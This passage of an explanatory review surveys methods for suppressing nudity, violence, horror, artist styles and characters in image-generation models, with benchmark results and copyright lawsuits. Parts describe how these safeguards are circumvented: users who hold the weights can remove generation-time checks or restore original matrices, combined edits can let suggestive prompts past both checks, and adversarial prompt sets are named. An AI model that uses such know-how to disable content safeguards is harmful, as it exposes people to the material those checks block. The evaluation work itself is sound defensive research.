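Two further settings control how much of the picture changes. During a warm-up period the method does nothing, so that the composition can form. A momentum term records which parts keep moving towards the unwanted content, so that the later correction is stronger there. At the weakest of its four levels, the method waits 15 steps and uses a threshold of 0, while at the strongest it starts at once and uses a threshold of 1, which includes almost everything. According to Schramowski and colleagues, the weak level removes splashes of blood but not severe injuries. On a nude figure, the medium level tends to add a bikini and the stronger ones something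 more like a dress.

The four settings, from weakest to strongest, reduced the share of inappropriate pictures on I2P from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%. A plain negative prompt reduced the share to 18%, about the same as the medium setting, but changed the pictures more. It also takes up the negative prompt field, which users may want for something else.

Safe Latent Diffusion works only because the model has learned what the unwanted content looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such material from the training data. They also point out that reversing the sign of $\gamma$ would produce more inappropriate pictures, and that others could use similar techniques for censorship. For that reason, they urge users of the method to state openly what it suppresses.

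### SAeUron: damping internal features

Guidance changes the network's final prediction at each step. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) intervenes earlier, in the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to express the activations as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Because only a few features are active at a time, each tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as butterflies or a brick texture. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to check models for concepts that earlier edits failed to remove.

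To train their sparse autoencoders, Cywiński and Deja generated pictures from 81,600 prompts with Stable Diffusion and recorded the activations of two cross-attention blocks, one for styles and one for objects, at all 50 denoising steps. A feature scores high for a concept if it is much more active in pictures of that concept than in other pictures. Few features score high, and on average about two were enough to identify an object.

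During generation, the autoencoder sits between two blocks of the U-Net and breaks the activations down into features. If a feature $f_i$ belongs to the unwanted concept and is more active than its average, the program replaces it:

$$f_i \rightarrow \gamma_c\,\mu_i\,f_i$$

The factor $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activity in pictures of the concept, and $\gamma_c$ is a negative number, −1 for all styles. The method therefore makes the feature's value negative instead of setting it to zero. The program then converts the features back into activations, adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and passes the result on.

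Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects. When SAeUron suppressed a style, a classifier failed to find it in 97% of pictures and still recognised the other styles in 99%. UCE suppressed styles slightly better, at 98%, but the classifier recognised the other styles in only 60% of pictures. Both methods did worse on objects, with rates of 84% for suppression and 90% for recognising other objects with SAeUron, and 94% and 39% with UCE. UCE preserved other objects far less well here than in its own paper's test with ten objects, so results on how well a method spares other concepts depend heavily on the test set.

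The benchmark also suits SAeUron because its autoencoder was trained on pictures of the same styles and objects that it later had to suppress. The method was less accurate on concepts missing from those pictures. *SAEmnesia* (2025) notes that training without labels can also spread one concept over several features, which makes the concept harder to suppress. That paper and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) both train the autoencoder with concept labels to divide its features more cleanly by concept.

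### Concept Corrector: checking half-finished pictures

Methods that start from text have trouble with prompts such as "A woman looking seductive", which can produce a nude without mentioning one. *Concept Corrector* looks at the picture instead. A half-finished picture is mostly noise, but the network's noise prediction $\hat{\epsilon}$ makes it possible to estimate the finished latent at any step:

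$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_t$ indicates how much of the original signal remains at that noise level. After 10 and again after 30 of the 50 steps, the program decodes this estimate into a picture and uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check it for a list of unwanted concepts. Bodies and birds are visible by the first check, while a painter's brushwork appears later.

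If the check finds nothing, generation continues normally. Otherwise, the program changes the cross-attention for the remaining steps so that the picture follows a replacement text, such as "Covered from neck to toe in clothing" for nudity or a balloon for a bird. After the earlier check, the replacement applies only to the regions that match the unwanted concept. After the later check, it applies to the whole picture, because few steps remain and a painting style covers everything.

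Without the method, 61.5% of pictures contained nudity. Checking only after 10 steps reduced this to 13.5%, checking only after 30 steps reduced it to 40%, and using both checks reduced it to 4%. When the researchers kept the checks but used ordinary negative guidance instead of replacing the attention, the rate was 48.5%, because guidance could no longer remove a body that was already there. The rates for birds, couches, Van Gogh and Monet were all below 5%. "Shock" fell only from 95% to 37%, probably because it covers so many different things.

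Like an ordinary output filter, *Concept Corrector* checks the picture, but it gives the user a different one, whereas a filter can only withhold it. Both can suppress only what their detectors recognise. The paper also tests a faster version that replaces the vision-language model with simple detectors, and reports similar results. But it used the same detectors to count failures, which gave this version an advantage it would not have in practice.

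### Cost, reversibility and control

| Method | Work beforehand | Extra time per picture | How to add a target | How to undo it with the files in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, RECE, SPEED | 1 to 5 seconds | None | Calculate a new edit | Copy back the original matrices |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | None | About 40% | Add words to a list | Delete the extra term |
| SAeUron | Training an autoencoder | About 10% | Select features, if the autoencoder has learned the concept | Leave out the autoencoder |
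| Concept Corrector | None, with an existing detector | About 50% to 200% | Name the concept and a replacement | Delete the checks |

*Concept Corrector* reports that a picture took 2.81 seconds without safeguards, 3.95 with Safe Latent Diffusion, and, with its own method, 4.26 using simple detectors or 8.48 using the vision-language model. For a busy service, the total time added to pictures soon exceeds the time an edit takes. Safe Latent Diffusion adds about as much time to one picture as UCE needs for its whole edit, although the two measurements come from different graphics cards.

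The operator can vary Safe Latent Diffusion from user to user and change its list of suppressed concepts at any time. Weight edits are less flexible. They are easy to undo if the operator kept the original matrices, which make up only about 2% of the U-Net, but correcting one mistake in a list of 100 targets requires recalculating the edit.

A company can enforce any of these methods on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the model can leave out the ones that act during generation, a weakness that *Concept Corrector* acknowledges in its own method. SAeUron held up well when Cywiński and Deja attacked it with specially constructed prompts, but they tested it with the autoencoder in place, and a user who has the files can remove it.

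Edits made with UCE, RECE or SPEED stay in the downloaded weights, but they help most if the original model was never public. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are already on many computers, and anyone who has them can keep using them or copy the old matrices into an edited version.

Editing a model with UCE can weaken Safe Latent Diffusion when a company uses both. If UCE gives "nudity" the same keys and values as an empty prompt, the model's predictions for the two become nearly identical. Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts the difference between those predictions, which shrinks towards zero for that word. A prompt that leads to nudity without naming it could then get past both safeguards, unless the company computes the difference with an unedited copy of the model.

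## How well do the methods suppress nudity and violence?

On ordinary prompts, the strongest methods suppress most nudity and violence in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They are less effective on horror, and some well-known methods that edit the model's weights fail when they have to suppress all three. On newer models, results depend so heavily on the test that two 2026 papers disagree about whether the same method works at all.

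### The 2023 result

Gandikota and colleagues reported in 2023 that ESD cut the number of I2P pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, or by 83%. Raising the strength $\eta$ from 1 to 3 increased the reduction to 88%, and raising it to 10 gave 92%.

NudeNet's false alarms inflate these counts. The researchers checked by hand and found that ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion had both removed male genitalia completely, so anything NudeNet still flagged under that label was an error. Such errors make up a larger share of the total as methods improve. If NudeNet wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures, it would add about 40 to each total, which is about 5% of 796 but 30% of 134.

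Erasing nudity did little to reduce violence. With only the word "nudity" erased, 37% of the pictures from I2P's violence prompts were inappropriate, compared with 43% before. Gandikota and colleagues then erased a list of 20 terms, including "violence", "blood" and "weapons", and the share fell to 24%. The share for sexual prompts hardly changed (17% instead of 16%).

### A benchmark with human labels

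Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the same conditions in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Their benchmark covers violence and horror as well as nudity, whereas most of the methods' own papers had tested only nudity.

The researchers combined I2P with three smaller prompt sets. The 4chan set consists of sentences from an anonymous image board. The Lexica set comes from searches for 34 terms from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, and the Template set inserts 30 phrases into one fixed sentence. The researchers generated 8,015 pictures with the unedited model. Three experts labelled each picture, and the majority decided. A picture could show more than one theme.

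| Prompt set | Prompts | Pictures | Nudity | Violence | Horror | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | 4,703 | 15.5% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 41.0% |
| 4chan | 500 | 1,500 | 15.0% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 23.1% |
| Lexica | 404 | 1,212 | 13.8% | 10.1% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Template | 30 | 600 | 27.3% | 33.2% | 34.3% | 75.8% |
| All | 5,637 | 8,015 | 16.0% | 11.0% | 21.5% | 42.3% |

Chen and colleagues also used these labels to test the detectors. NudeNet agreed with the experts about nudity in 81.8% of pictures. A program that never reported nudity would have done slightly better, because 84% of the pictures contained none. CLIP missed 65% of the violent pictures, and a safety classifier called MHSC missed 84% of the horror pictures.

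The researchers therefore chose a vision-language model and asked it whether a picture showed any of a theme's keywords. It found 95% of the horror pictures. This model, rather than the experts, then judged the pictures that the 13 methods produced.

### Toxic prompts and unsafe pictures

Chen and colleagues also scored every prompt with Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. All the 4chan prompts scored above 0.8, yet only 23% of the pictures made from them were unsafe, the lowest share of any set. Across the four sets, 26% of pictures from highly toxic prompts (0.5 or more) were unsafe, compared with 44% for moderately toxic prompts and 53% for mild ones (below 0.2).

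Many 4chan prompts express an opinion without describing anything a model could draw, so a hateful sentence about a group may just produce a picture of a person. A polite prompt can still lead to an unsafe picture through a symbol or a suggestive setting.

About nine in ten of the pictures from highly toxic prompts came from the 4chan set. In the other three sets, highly toxic prompts led to unsafe pictures roughly half the time, about as often as milder prompts did, so the overall result doesn't mean that toxic wording makes pictures safer.

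Toxicity is still a poor basis for a filter. Rejecting every prompt with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more would have stopped only about an eighth of the unsafe pictures, and three quarters of the pictures it stopped would have been harmless. A blacklist written for image prompts could do better, since the Template prompts name their subjects openly, but it would miss prompts that suggest a scene without naming it.

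### How the 13 methods compare

The benchmark's main measure is the percentage reduction in unsafe pictures. If the original model generates 100 violent pictures and the edited model generates 30, the reduction is 70%. A negative figure means the edited model generates more unsafe pictures than the original.

The 13 entries include three strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion and two versions of ESD. Four other methods need a short introduction:

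- AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against prompts that an automated search has found to bring the concept back.
- SalUn uses unsafe pictures to find the weights that matter most for the concept, and then trains those weights to associate it with safe pictures.
- SelfD uses safe pictures to learn a direction that leads away from the concept.
- SPM adds a small adapter that has less effect the further a prompt is from the target in meaning.

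The table gives the reductions on I2P. For the first three columns, the researchers suppressed one theme at a time, and for the last column they suppressed all three together.

| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 97% | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 91% | 97% | 83% | 81% |
| Negative prompt | 83% | 95% | 74% | 74% |
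| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 94% | 45% | 71% |
| SalUn | 81% | 76% | 36% | 62% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 67% | 88% | 68% | 60% |
| SelfD | 73% | 61% | 36% | 58% |
| MACE | 65% | 57% | −14% | 33% |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 47% | 79% | 27% | 28% |
| UCE | 65% | 65% | 5% | 23% |
| ESD-x | 42% | 40% | 17% | 10% |
| SPM | 8% | 19% | 10% | 7% |
| ESD-u | 64% | 18% | 2% | 6% |

The order in the last column stays the same when results are averaged over all four prompt sets. But results can differ a lot between sets. For example, MACE's reduction was 67% on Template and only 10% on 4chan.

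The top three entries all act during generation. Among the methods that change the weights and so reach every user, AdvUnlearn did best overall, but its training took ten hours. SalUn did better on nudity, though its result depends on how many pictures it learns from. It reduced nudity by 25% with 20 pictures, 81% with 200 and 97% with 1,000. Filtering the training data, the other approach that reaches every user, did worse than almost any edit. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, produced only 2% fewer unsafe pictures than version 1.4 across the four sets.

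ESD-u fell furthest short of its original reputation. It reduced nudity by 72% when targeting the single word "nudity" and by 64% when targeting four related words, but it reduced unsafe pictures by only 6% when targeting 14 words from all three themes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to settings that need tuning for each concept. They used the settings recommended in each method's own paper, which puts methods tuned for nudity at a disadvantage on other concepts. ESD can work with a long list, as the earlier test with 20 terms showed, so a developer who tuned it for violence might get considerably better results.

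### Violence, horror and the problem of definition

In this benchmark, eight of the 13 methods suppressed violence better than nudity. The median reduction was 76% for violence, 67% for nudity and 36% for horror. Every method did worse on horror than on violence, and all but two did worse on horror than on nudity.

Chen and colleagues explain that nudity and violence usually involve something concrete, such as a body part or blood, while horror often comes from atmosphere and symbols. An edit that suppresses skeletons may leave a dark corridor just as frightening. MACE even increased the amount of horror detected, possibly because it damaged the model's pictures of people and the detector misclassified distorted faces as horror.

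Violence and horror are harder than nudity to define in a few words. Researchers tested this by putting a single keyword in the negative prompt and checking how much it suppressed unsafe images from prompts about related keywords.

| Word in the negative prompt | Reduction for prompts about the same word | Reduction for prompts about related words |
|---|---|---|
| nudity | 100% | "seductive" 100%, "sex" 80%, "genitalia" 60% |
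| violence | 100% | "corpse" 89%, "fight" 74%, "weapons" 70%, "blood" 39% |
| weapons | 100% | "corpse" 63%, "blood" 17%, "violence" 13%, "fight" 0% |
| horror | 56% | "disturbing" 100%, "distorted face" 78%, "exposed bone" 44%, "human flesh" 5% |

These percentages are probably based on about 20 pictures each, so only the large differences are meaningful. Still, suppressing the word "nudity" covers its theme fairly well, while suppressing "violence" leaves most of the blood and suppressing "horror" leaves nearly all the human flesh. A developer therefore has to suppress several words for the broader themes and guess which ones to use.

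The themes also overlap. For example, blood in a fist fight counts as violence, but blood on the wall of an empty house looks more like horror. Chen and colleagues put self-harm under violence because the pictures look similar, and left out hate because it depends too much on context to label consistently.

The good results for violence may be partly due to how the researchers defined it. They used the same keywords, "violence", "fight", "corpse", "weapons" and "blood", for both the suppression methods and the detector. Both could therefore miss other kinds of violence, such as the riots in Cai and colleagues' examples.

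### Results on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5

Three 2026 papers provide results for newer models. In the table, "own method" is the one that each paper proposes.

| Paper and model | Measure | Unedited | UCE | ESD | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EraseAnything++*, FLUX.1 dev | Exposed body parts, all 4,703 I2P prompts | 605 | 173 | 312 | 182 |
| *GEM*, FLUX.1 dev | Pictures with nudity, 931 I2P prompts | 20.2% | 18.7% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
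| *GEM*, FLUX.1 dev | Offensive pictures, prompts that mention blood | 83.9% | 79.8% | 73.7% | 50.8% |
| *TEA*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | Pictures with nudity, adversarial prompts | 42.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 7.5% |

UCE left the fewest detections in total, and *EraseAnything++* left the second fewest. Their order reverses if only buttocks, female breasts and genitalia are counted, with 40 detections for *EraseAnything++* and 50 for UCE, compared with 200 for the unedited model. The total also includes bellies, armpits and feet, which make up 377 of the unedited model's 605 detections.

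Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, have the frozen original model make two predictions for the same half-finished picture, one for the unsafe prompt and one for a harmless anchor. They then train a copy with the loss

$$L = \max(0,\ d_{\text{pos}} - \eta\, d_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $d_{\text{pos}}$ is the distance from the copy's prediction to the harmless one, and $d_{\text{neg}}$ is its distance to the unsafe one. At $\eta = 1$, the setting used for nudity, the loss reaches zero once the copy's prediction is at least as close to the harmless prediction as to the unsafe one. The training covers only the first steps of generation and takes three and a half minutes.

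GEM worked best on simple requests. For prompts such as "a photo of a naked person", the share of pictures with nudity fell from 77% to 10%, and for equally plain requests for gore, the share of offensive pictures fell from 100% to zero. It was less effective on longer prompts. On a set of risky prompts from another benchmark, nudity fell from 51.6% to 19.6%, while half the pictures from prompts that mention blood remained offensive. The gore results come from the Q16 classifier, which detects offensive content in general, so some of the pictures it flagged may have contained no gore.

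For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, changed only the text encoders. They took 50 explicit prompts and paired each with five harmless versions, such as "a topless woman in garden" with "a woman in summer dress in garden". A small network learns to tell the encoder's output for the two kinds of prompt apart, while the encoder learns to make this impossible. A second loss keeps the harmless prompts close to their original meaning. The reasoning behind the method is an inequality:

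$$R_{\text{explicit}} \le R_{\text{harmless}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

$R$ is the probability that a prompt of a given kind produces nudity, and $d$, which runs from 0 to 2, measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the two kinds apart. If $d$ is zero, explicit prompts produce nudity no more often than harmless ones. But the inequality applies only to the kinds of prompt that $d$ compares, so robustness to unusual prompts has to be tested by experiment.

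Farashah and colleagues ran these experiments with three sets of adversarial prompts that other researchers had made to get past safeguards. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 43.3% to 5.4% on the MMA set, from 38.0% to 6.3% on Ring-A-Bell and from 47.1% to 10.7% on P4D. The better of the two rival methods averaged 24.9%.

The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 92.6% of the same kinds of prompt, more than twice the rate of version 3.5. This is weak evidence that the newer model is safer, because the prompts target older versions and may work less well on version 3.5. For the same reason, the 7.5% figure may be too low for prompts designed against version 3.5. For ordinary prompts, Farashah and colleagues give I2P results only for version 1.4, where NudeNet found eight exposed body parts after the edit.

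### Which figures can be compared

Even figures for the same unedited model can differ. Gandikota and colleagues found 796 pictures with at least one exposed body part in Stable Diffusion 1.4's output on I2P, while Gong and colleagues found only 646 exposed body parts in total. Both counts cannot be right under the same counting rules, because 796 such pictures must contain at least 796 exposed body parts. For this reason, and because the models differ, the 134 pictures that remained after ESD are not comparable with the 182 body parts that remained after *EraseAnything++*.

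UCE's results on FLUX.1 dev are further apart. In *EraseAnything++*, it cut the number of exposed body parts by 71%. Grebe and colleagues found that it cut the share of pictures with nudity by only 7%. Both papers used NudeNet with a confidence threshold of 0.6, but they used different prompts and measures. Those differences alone seem too small to explain the gap. Each team had to adapt UCE to FLUX's joint attention, and the two versions may not be equivalent.

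Farashah et al. and Grebe et al. both report results on MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, but for different models. On MMA they also used different thresholds, 0.45 and 0.6. A lower threshold flags more pictures, so TEA's 5.4% and GEM's 1.7% on that set don't show which method is better. The reductions in Chen et al.'s benchmark were measured with a different detector.

Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, as long as the difference is larger than chance variation. Grebe and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell results for EraseFlow, the strongest earlier method in their tests, varied by 3.7 percentage points between training runs. GEM's lead of almost 14 points on Ring-A-Bell is much larger than that, but its one-point lead on P4D could easily disappear in another run.

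## Do the methods protect artists and copyright holders?

Editing a model's weights can stop people from imitating an artist just by typing the artist's name. It does much less to address the legal claims that artists and film studios have brought. Many of those claims concern how developers trained their models and what the weights contain, while suppression mainly changes the pictures the models produce.

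### The 2023 artist study

Most tests of style suppression rely on a classifier or a CLIP score, but Gandikota and colleagues used human judges. They chose four artists whom Stable Diffusion reportedly imitated (Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng) and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. For each, they collected 40 genuine works through Google Image Search and wrote 40 prompts, such as "Art by Kelly McKernan". They generated images from these prompts with the original model, models edited with ESD-x, and two methods that act during generation. They also gathered 12 to 25 works from a similar human artist or series for each, such as Kirbi Fagan for McKernan and *Tokyo Ghoul* for *Ajin*.

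The 13 participants saw each picture next to five genuine works and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. They gave about 170 answers each, roughly 2,200 in all.

| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Genuine work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Imitation by the unedited model | 3.21 |
| Work by a similar human artist | 3.16 |
| Imitation with a negative prompt | 2.22 |
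| Imitation with Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| Imitation after ESD-x | 1.12 |

A score of 1.12 is close to the lowest possible. If participants had used only ones and twos, 88% of their answers would have been ones. The gap between Safe Latent Diffusion and the negative prompt could easily be chance with so few participants, but the drop from 3.21 to 1.12 is too large for that.

The participants may have been reacting to the subjects of the edited pictures as well as their style. A prompt like "Art by Kelly McKernan" contains almost nothing except the name, so once the name has lost its effect, the model has no other guidance about what to draw. The edited pictures may therefore have differed from McKernan's in subject too, which could help explain why they scored so far below the work of a similar human artist.

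Every prompt in the study also named the artist, and ESD-x works mainly on such prompts. A user may still get the style by describing it in other words, or could name a different artist with a similar style. Participants rated works by the similar human artists almost as highly as the unedited model's imitations, so a user who can't get McKernan's style might ask for Fagan's and lose little, if the model imitates Fagan equally well. ESD-x allows this because it is designed to leave other artists' styles intact. Participants also saw pictures in one artist's style from models in which a different artist had been erased, and ESD-x's pictures were the most likely to pass as genuine.

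Later methods such as UCE and SAeUron suppress named styles about as reliably, though a classifier made that judgment, not human viewers.

### Characters, logos and copied pictures

Characters seem easier to suppress than styles, since most people ask for them by name and a viewer can tell at once whether the edit worked. Kumari and colleagues, for example, erased four characters from one model together. It is harder to decide how much of a character may remain. SPEED leaves Snoopy with a higher CLIP score than RECE does, and its developers consider a lower score unnecessary once he has disappeared. Neither score measures whether viewers still recognise the dog, which is what a rights holder would want to know.

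A model can also draw a character whose name has been suppressed, for example when a prompt describes Superman's costume instead of naming him. Commercial services have the same weakness. VN.ai, a start-up that checks AI output for copyright problems, tested 15 popular models, and all of them drew protected characters at least once from prompts that didn't name them, according to a summary on the Russian film site Фильм Про, *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*. A single such image was enough to count against a model, and VN.ai has a commercial interest in finding problems. But the results differed between models. Midjourney v8.1 reproduced Hollywood studios' characters most often, and it put characters in unsuitable scenes, such as violent ones, for 37% of text prompts.

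Researchers have paid less attention to logos. None of the eleven recent papers compared earlier has a logo among its main targets. *EraseAnything++* mentions Nike, but as an example of a name that users may misspell.

The narrowest target for suppression is a single memorised picture. Kumari and colleagues could suppress individual ones, but the developer has to know that the model has memorised the picture. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports finding only about a hundred such copies among 175 million generated pictures, so a photographer can't count on the developer finding a copy of their work before someone else does. Developers can delete duplicates before training without knowing which pictures the model would memorise.

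### What copyright covers

The legal case for erasure holds only if the law protects the target concept, the infringement lies in something the edit changes, and the edit changes it enough to end the infringement.

Copyright generally doesn't protect a style. The US Copyright Act protects the way an author expresses an idea, and expressly excludes ideas and concepts. Another painter may study McKernan's colours and brushwork and use them in a new picture, as long as it doesn't copy protected parts of McKernan's own works. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that they had not seen the model directly copy specific works by their five artists. Their participants were therefore judging style, which copyright mostly leaves others free to imitate, and an artist whose style a developer erases gets more protection than the statute offers. Respecting artists' consent may still be a good reason to erase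 their styles. Copyright is even less relevant to the popular test cases of Van Gogh and Monet, whose paintings are old enough for anyone to copy.

The Lanham Act, the main US trade mark statute, can protect an artist's name separately from copyright because it covers false suggestions that somebody endorses a product. *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the best-known lawsuit by artists over image generators, includes claims under this Act against Midjourney. An edit that acts mainly on names is more relevant to such a claim than to a copyright claim about style.

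Copyright claims are stronger for characters, because US courts can protect a sufficiently distinctive character independently of any one drawing. A new picture of Darth Vader in an invented scene may therefore infringe even if it copies no existing frame. Infringement is easier still to show for a near-identical copy of a photograph, because the rights holder can compare the two pictures directly. In both cases the developer can still raise a defence such as fair use, which permits some copying without a licence under US law.

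So the legal argument is weakest for styles, the target that first brought artists into the debate, and strongest for characters and individual pictures.

### Training, weights and pictures

Even when the law protects the target, the alleged infringement may have happened before anyone typed a prompt. A regional court in Munich distinguished several acts in a case about music, in which the German collecting society GEMA sued the song generator Suno over six compositions. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of the British journalists' union, quotes a law firm's summary of the four infringements that the court found. They show where suppression could make a difference:

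| Infringement found in Munich | What suppressing the output could change |
|---|---|
| Copying the songs for training | Nothing, because the copying has already happened |
| Copying through memorisation in the model | Possibly something, if nobody can get the songs out any more |
| Making the songs available by offering the model | Possibly something, on the same condition |
| Copying and publishing through the outputs | The number of infringing songs |

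Editing a model after training does not change how its training data was obtained or copied. The Munich court found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions, and that would remain true even if Suno's model never produced another recognisable song. A US appeals court has also held that a company's copying of protected material to build its training data was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The defendant was a defunct legal research start-up, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases soon.

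Suppression could still matter indirectly to a training claim in the United States. Judges deciding fair use consider, among other factors, whether the copying harms the market for the original. A developer could argue that a model does little harm to the market for Darth Vader if it cannot draw him. Artists could reply, with good reason, that when a publisher uses the model for a book cover instead of hiring an illustrator, the illustrator loses the job whether or not the model can imitate anyone by name.

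Courts disagree about whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. The Freelance reports that the Munich court treated a memorised song as a copy because people can get the original back out of the model, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. This contradicted an earlier ruling by the High Court in London in a case between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI. Under the Munich reasoning, an edit would have to do more than stop ordinary prompts from reproducing a work. If a determined user could still recover it, the rights holder could argue that the model had contained a copy all along. This risk is greater for developers who publish the weights, since anyone can then try to recover the work.

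Suppression is best suited to legal claims about the images a model produces. European law may be moving towards holding developers responsible for outputs. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini model infringe copyright. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* describes this as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. The opinion concerns text and is not a ruling, but images raise a similar problem.

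### Why removal and suppression differ in law

Bogen and colleagues argue that developers and lawmakers often confuse removing the influence of particular training data with suppressing a kind of output. The two goals call for different methods, and the law may treat the results differently. For instance, someone who asks a company to delete their data under European privacy law may not be asking for any change to what the model produces.

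A developer can remove the influence of copyrighted images from a model without preventing it from producing similar pictures, and the reverse is also possible. If a developer deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman and trains a new model from scratch, those images have no influence on the new model. It may still draw a figure that closely resembles him, as CommonCanvas does with Mickey Mouse, and a rights holder could object to that picture. If the developer instead keeps the old model and blocks pictures of Spiderman, fewer of them reach users, but the model was still trained on the copyrighted images.

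Bogen and colleagues also see no obviously right way to turn an open-ended aim like deleting "Spiderman" into a task for a computer. They object to relying on suppression not only because it makes errors but also because whether a picture breaks the law can depend on how someone uses it. The same picture of Spiderman might appear in a parody or on T-shirts for sale, and a filter or an edited model has no information about that later use. They compare generative AI to the personal computer, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a musical, and they doubt that unlearning methods will ever ensure full legal compliance.

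### The value of imperfect suppression

The best reply is that full compliance is too high a standard. Most safeguards fail sometimes, and a model that draws Spiderman on 5% of requests instead of 95% creates far fewer pictures for a rights holder to worry about. Bogen and colleagues accept part of this argument, granting that the techniques may offer limited benefits. They also advise policymakers on what to expect from reasonable best efforts, which would make little sense if imperfect efforts had no value.

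How much suppression helps a developer in court depends on the kind of damages sought. A rights holder seeking compensation for actual losses may recover less when there are fewer infringing pictures. But US law also allows statutory damages, which courts set per infringed work, not per copy. Cutting the number of infringing pictures of one character from a million to 50,000 might therefore change little, because the number of infringed works could stay the same. An honest attempt at suppression could still reduce the damages, since courts can award much more for wilful infringement.

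Intent also matters when a user infringes copyright and a court must decide whether the company is liable too. Midjourney wants to narrow the studios' case against it by relying on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited such liability for internet providers. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' response that companies can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement. A service that tries to block characters is harder to accuse of promoting infringement than one that uses them in its advertising, even if some pictures of them get through.

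Suppression helps with disputes over outputs, but does little for an artist who objects that a company trained on their work without asking. It may even weaken that artist's position in practice, because the artist has less evidence that the developer used their work if the model no longer shows obvious traces of it.

### The lawsuits in December 2026

Artists including McKernan sued Stability AI and other companies in *Andersen v. Stability AI* in January 2023, two months before Gandikota and colleagues published ESD. The case is still far from a decision. On 28 September 2026, Judge William Orrick postponed the hearing on whether the artists may sue on behalf of a class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), a summary of the order, gives the new date as 29 September 2027. The original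 date was 4 November 2026, and a February order had already moved it once. There is no trial date, although the judge wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." Copyright claims continue against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway.

In Britain, Getty Images lost its copyright claim against Stability AI in the High Court in 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's attempt to reverse that result in the Court of Appeal. One difficulty for the claim over training was that the alleged copying took place outside the United Kingdom. The High Court did hold Stability AI liable for infringing Getty's trade marks in its outputs, and *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) explains that the company could not pass that liability on to its users. The infringing images reproduced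 Getty's watermarks, which concept erasure could plausibly have prevented because suppressing a watermark is a fairly narrow task.

The film studios' case concerns characters more directly. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of figures such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. Warner Bros. sued a few months later, and the court has joined the two suits. Midjourney argues that training on copyrighted characters is fair use. According to Moon (2026), in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*, the company asked the court in July 2026 to make the studios reveal more about their own use of AI. A judge had limited this disclosure to AI used for pictures and videos aimed at consumers. According to Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, the company wants it to cover internal uses such as storyboards, because these might show that the studios also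 train models on unlicensed work.

The studios are also examining how Midjourney trained its models. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an arrangement under which Midjourney must copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. That data could show which films and programmes were used to train each version, which no test of suppressed outputs would reveal.

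No court has ruled in either American case on whether the image generators infringed copyright, so it is still unsettled what a developer would have to suppress. According to Сизов, the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has said that they want Midjourney to stop copying their films and programmes but don't want to close its business. If the studios won an order limited to pictures of their characters, Midjourney might be able to comply by blocking prompts and filtering outputs, since it runs its own service. An order about training could require it to delete data or build a new model.

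Rights holders have also obtained some suppression through formal demands. Фильм Про reports that in VN.ai's tests, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 reproduced protected characters noticeably less after Hollywood studios demanded that it stop, but doesn't report which technique ByteDance used. A large studio can credibly threaten to sue and can point to characters that the law clearly protects, while an illustrator with a recognisable style has neither advantage.

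## Can the methods prevent sexual images of real people and of children?

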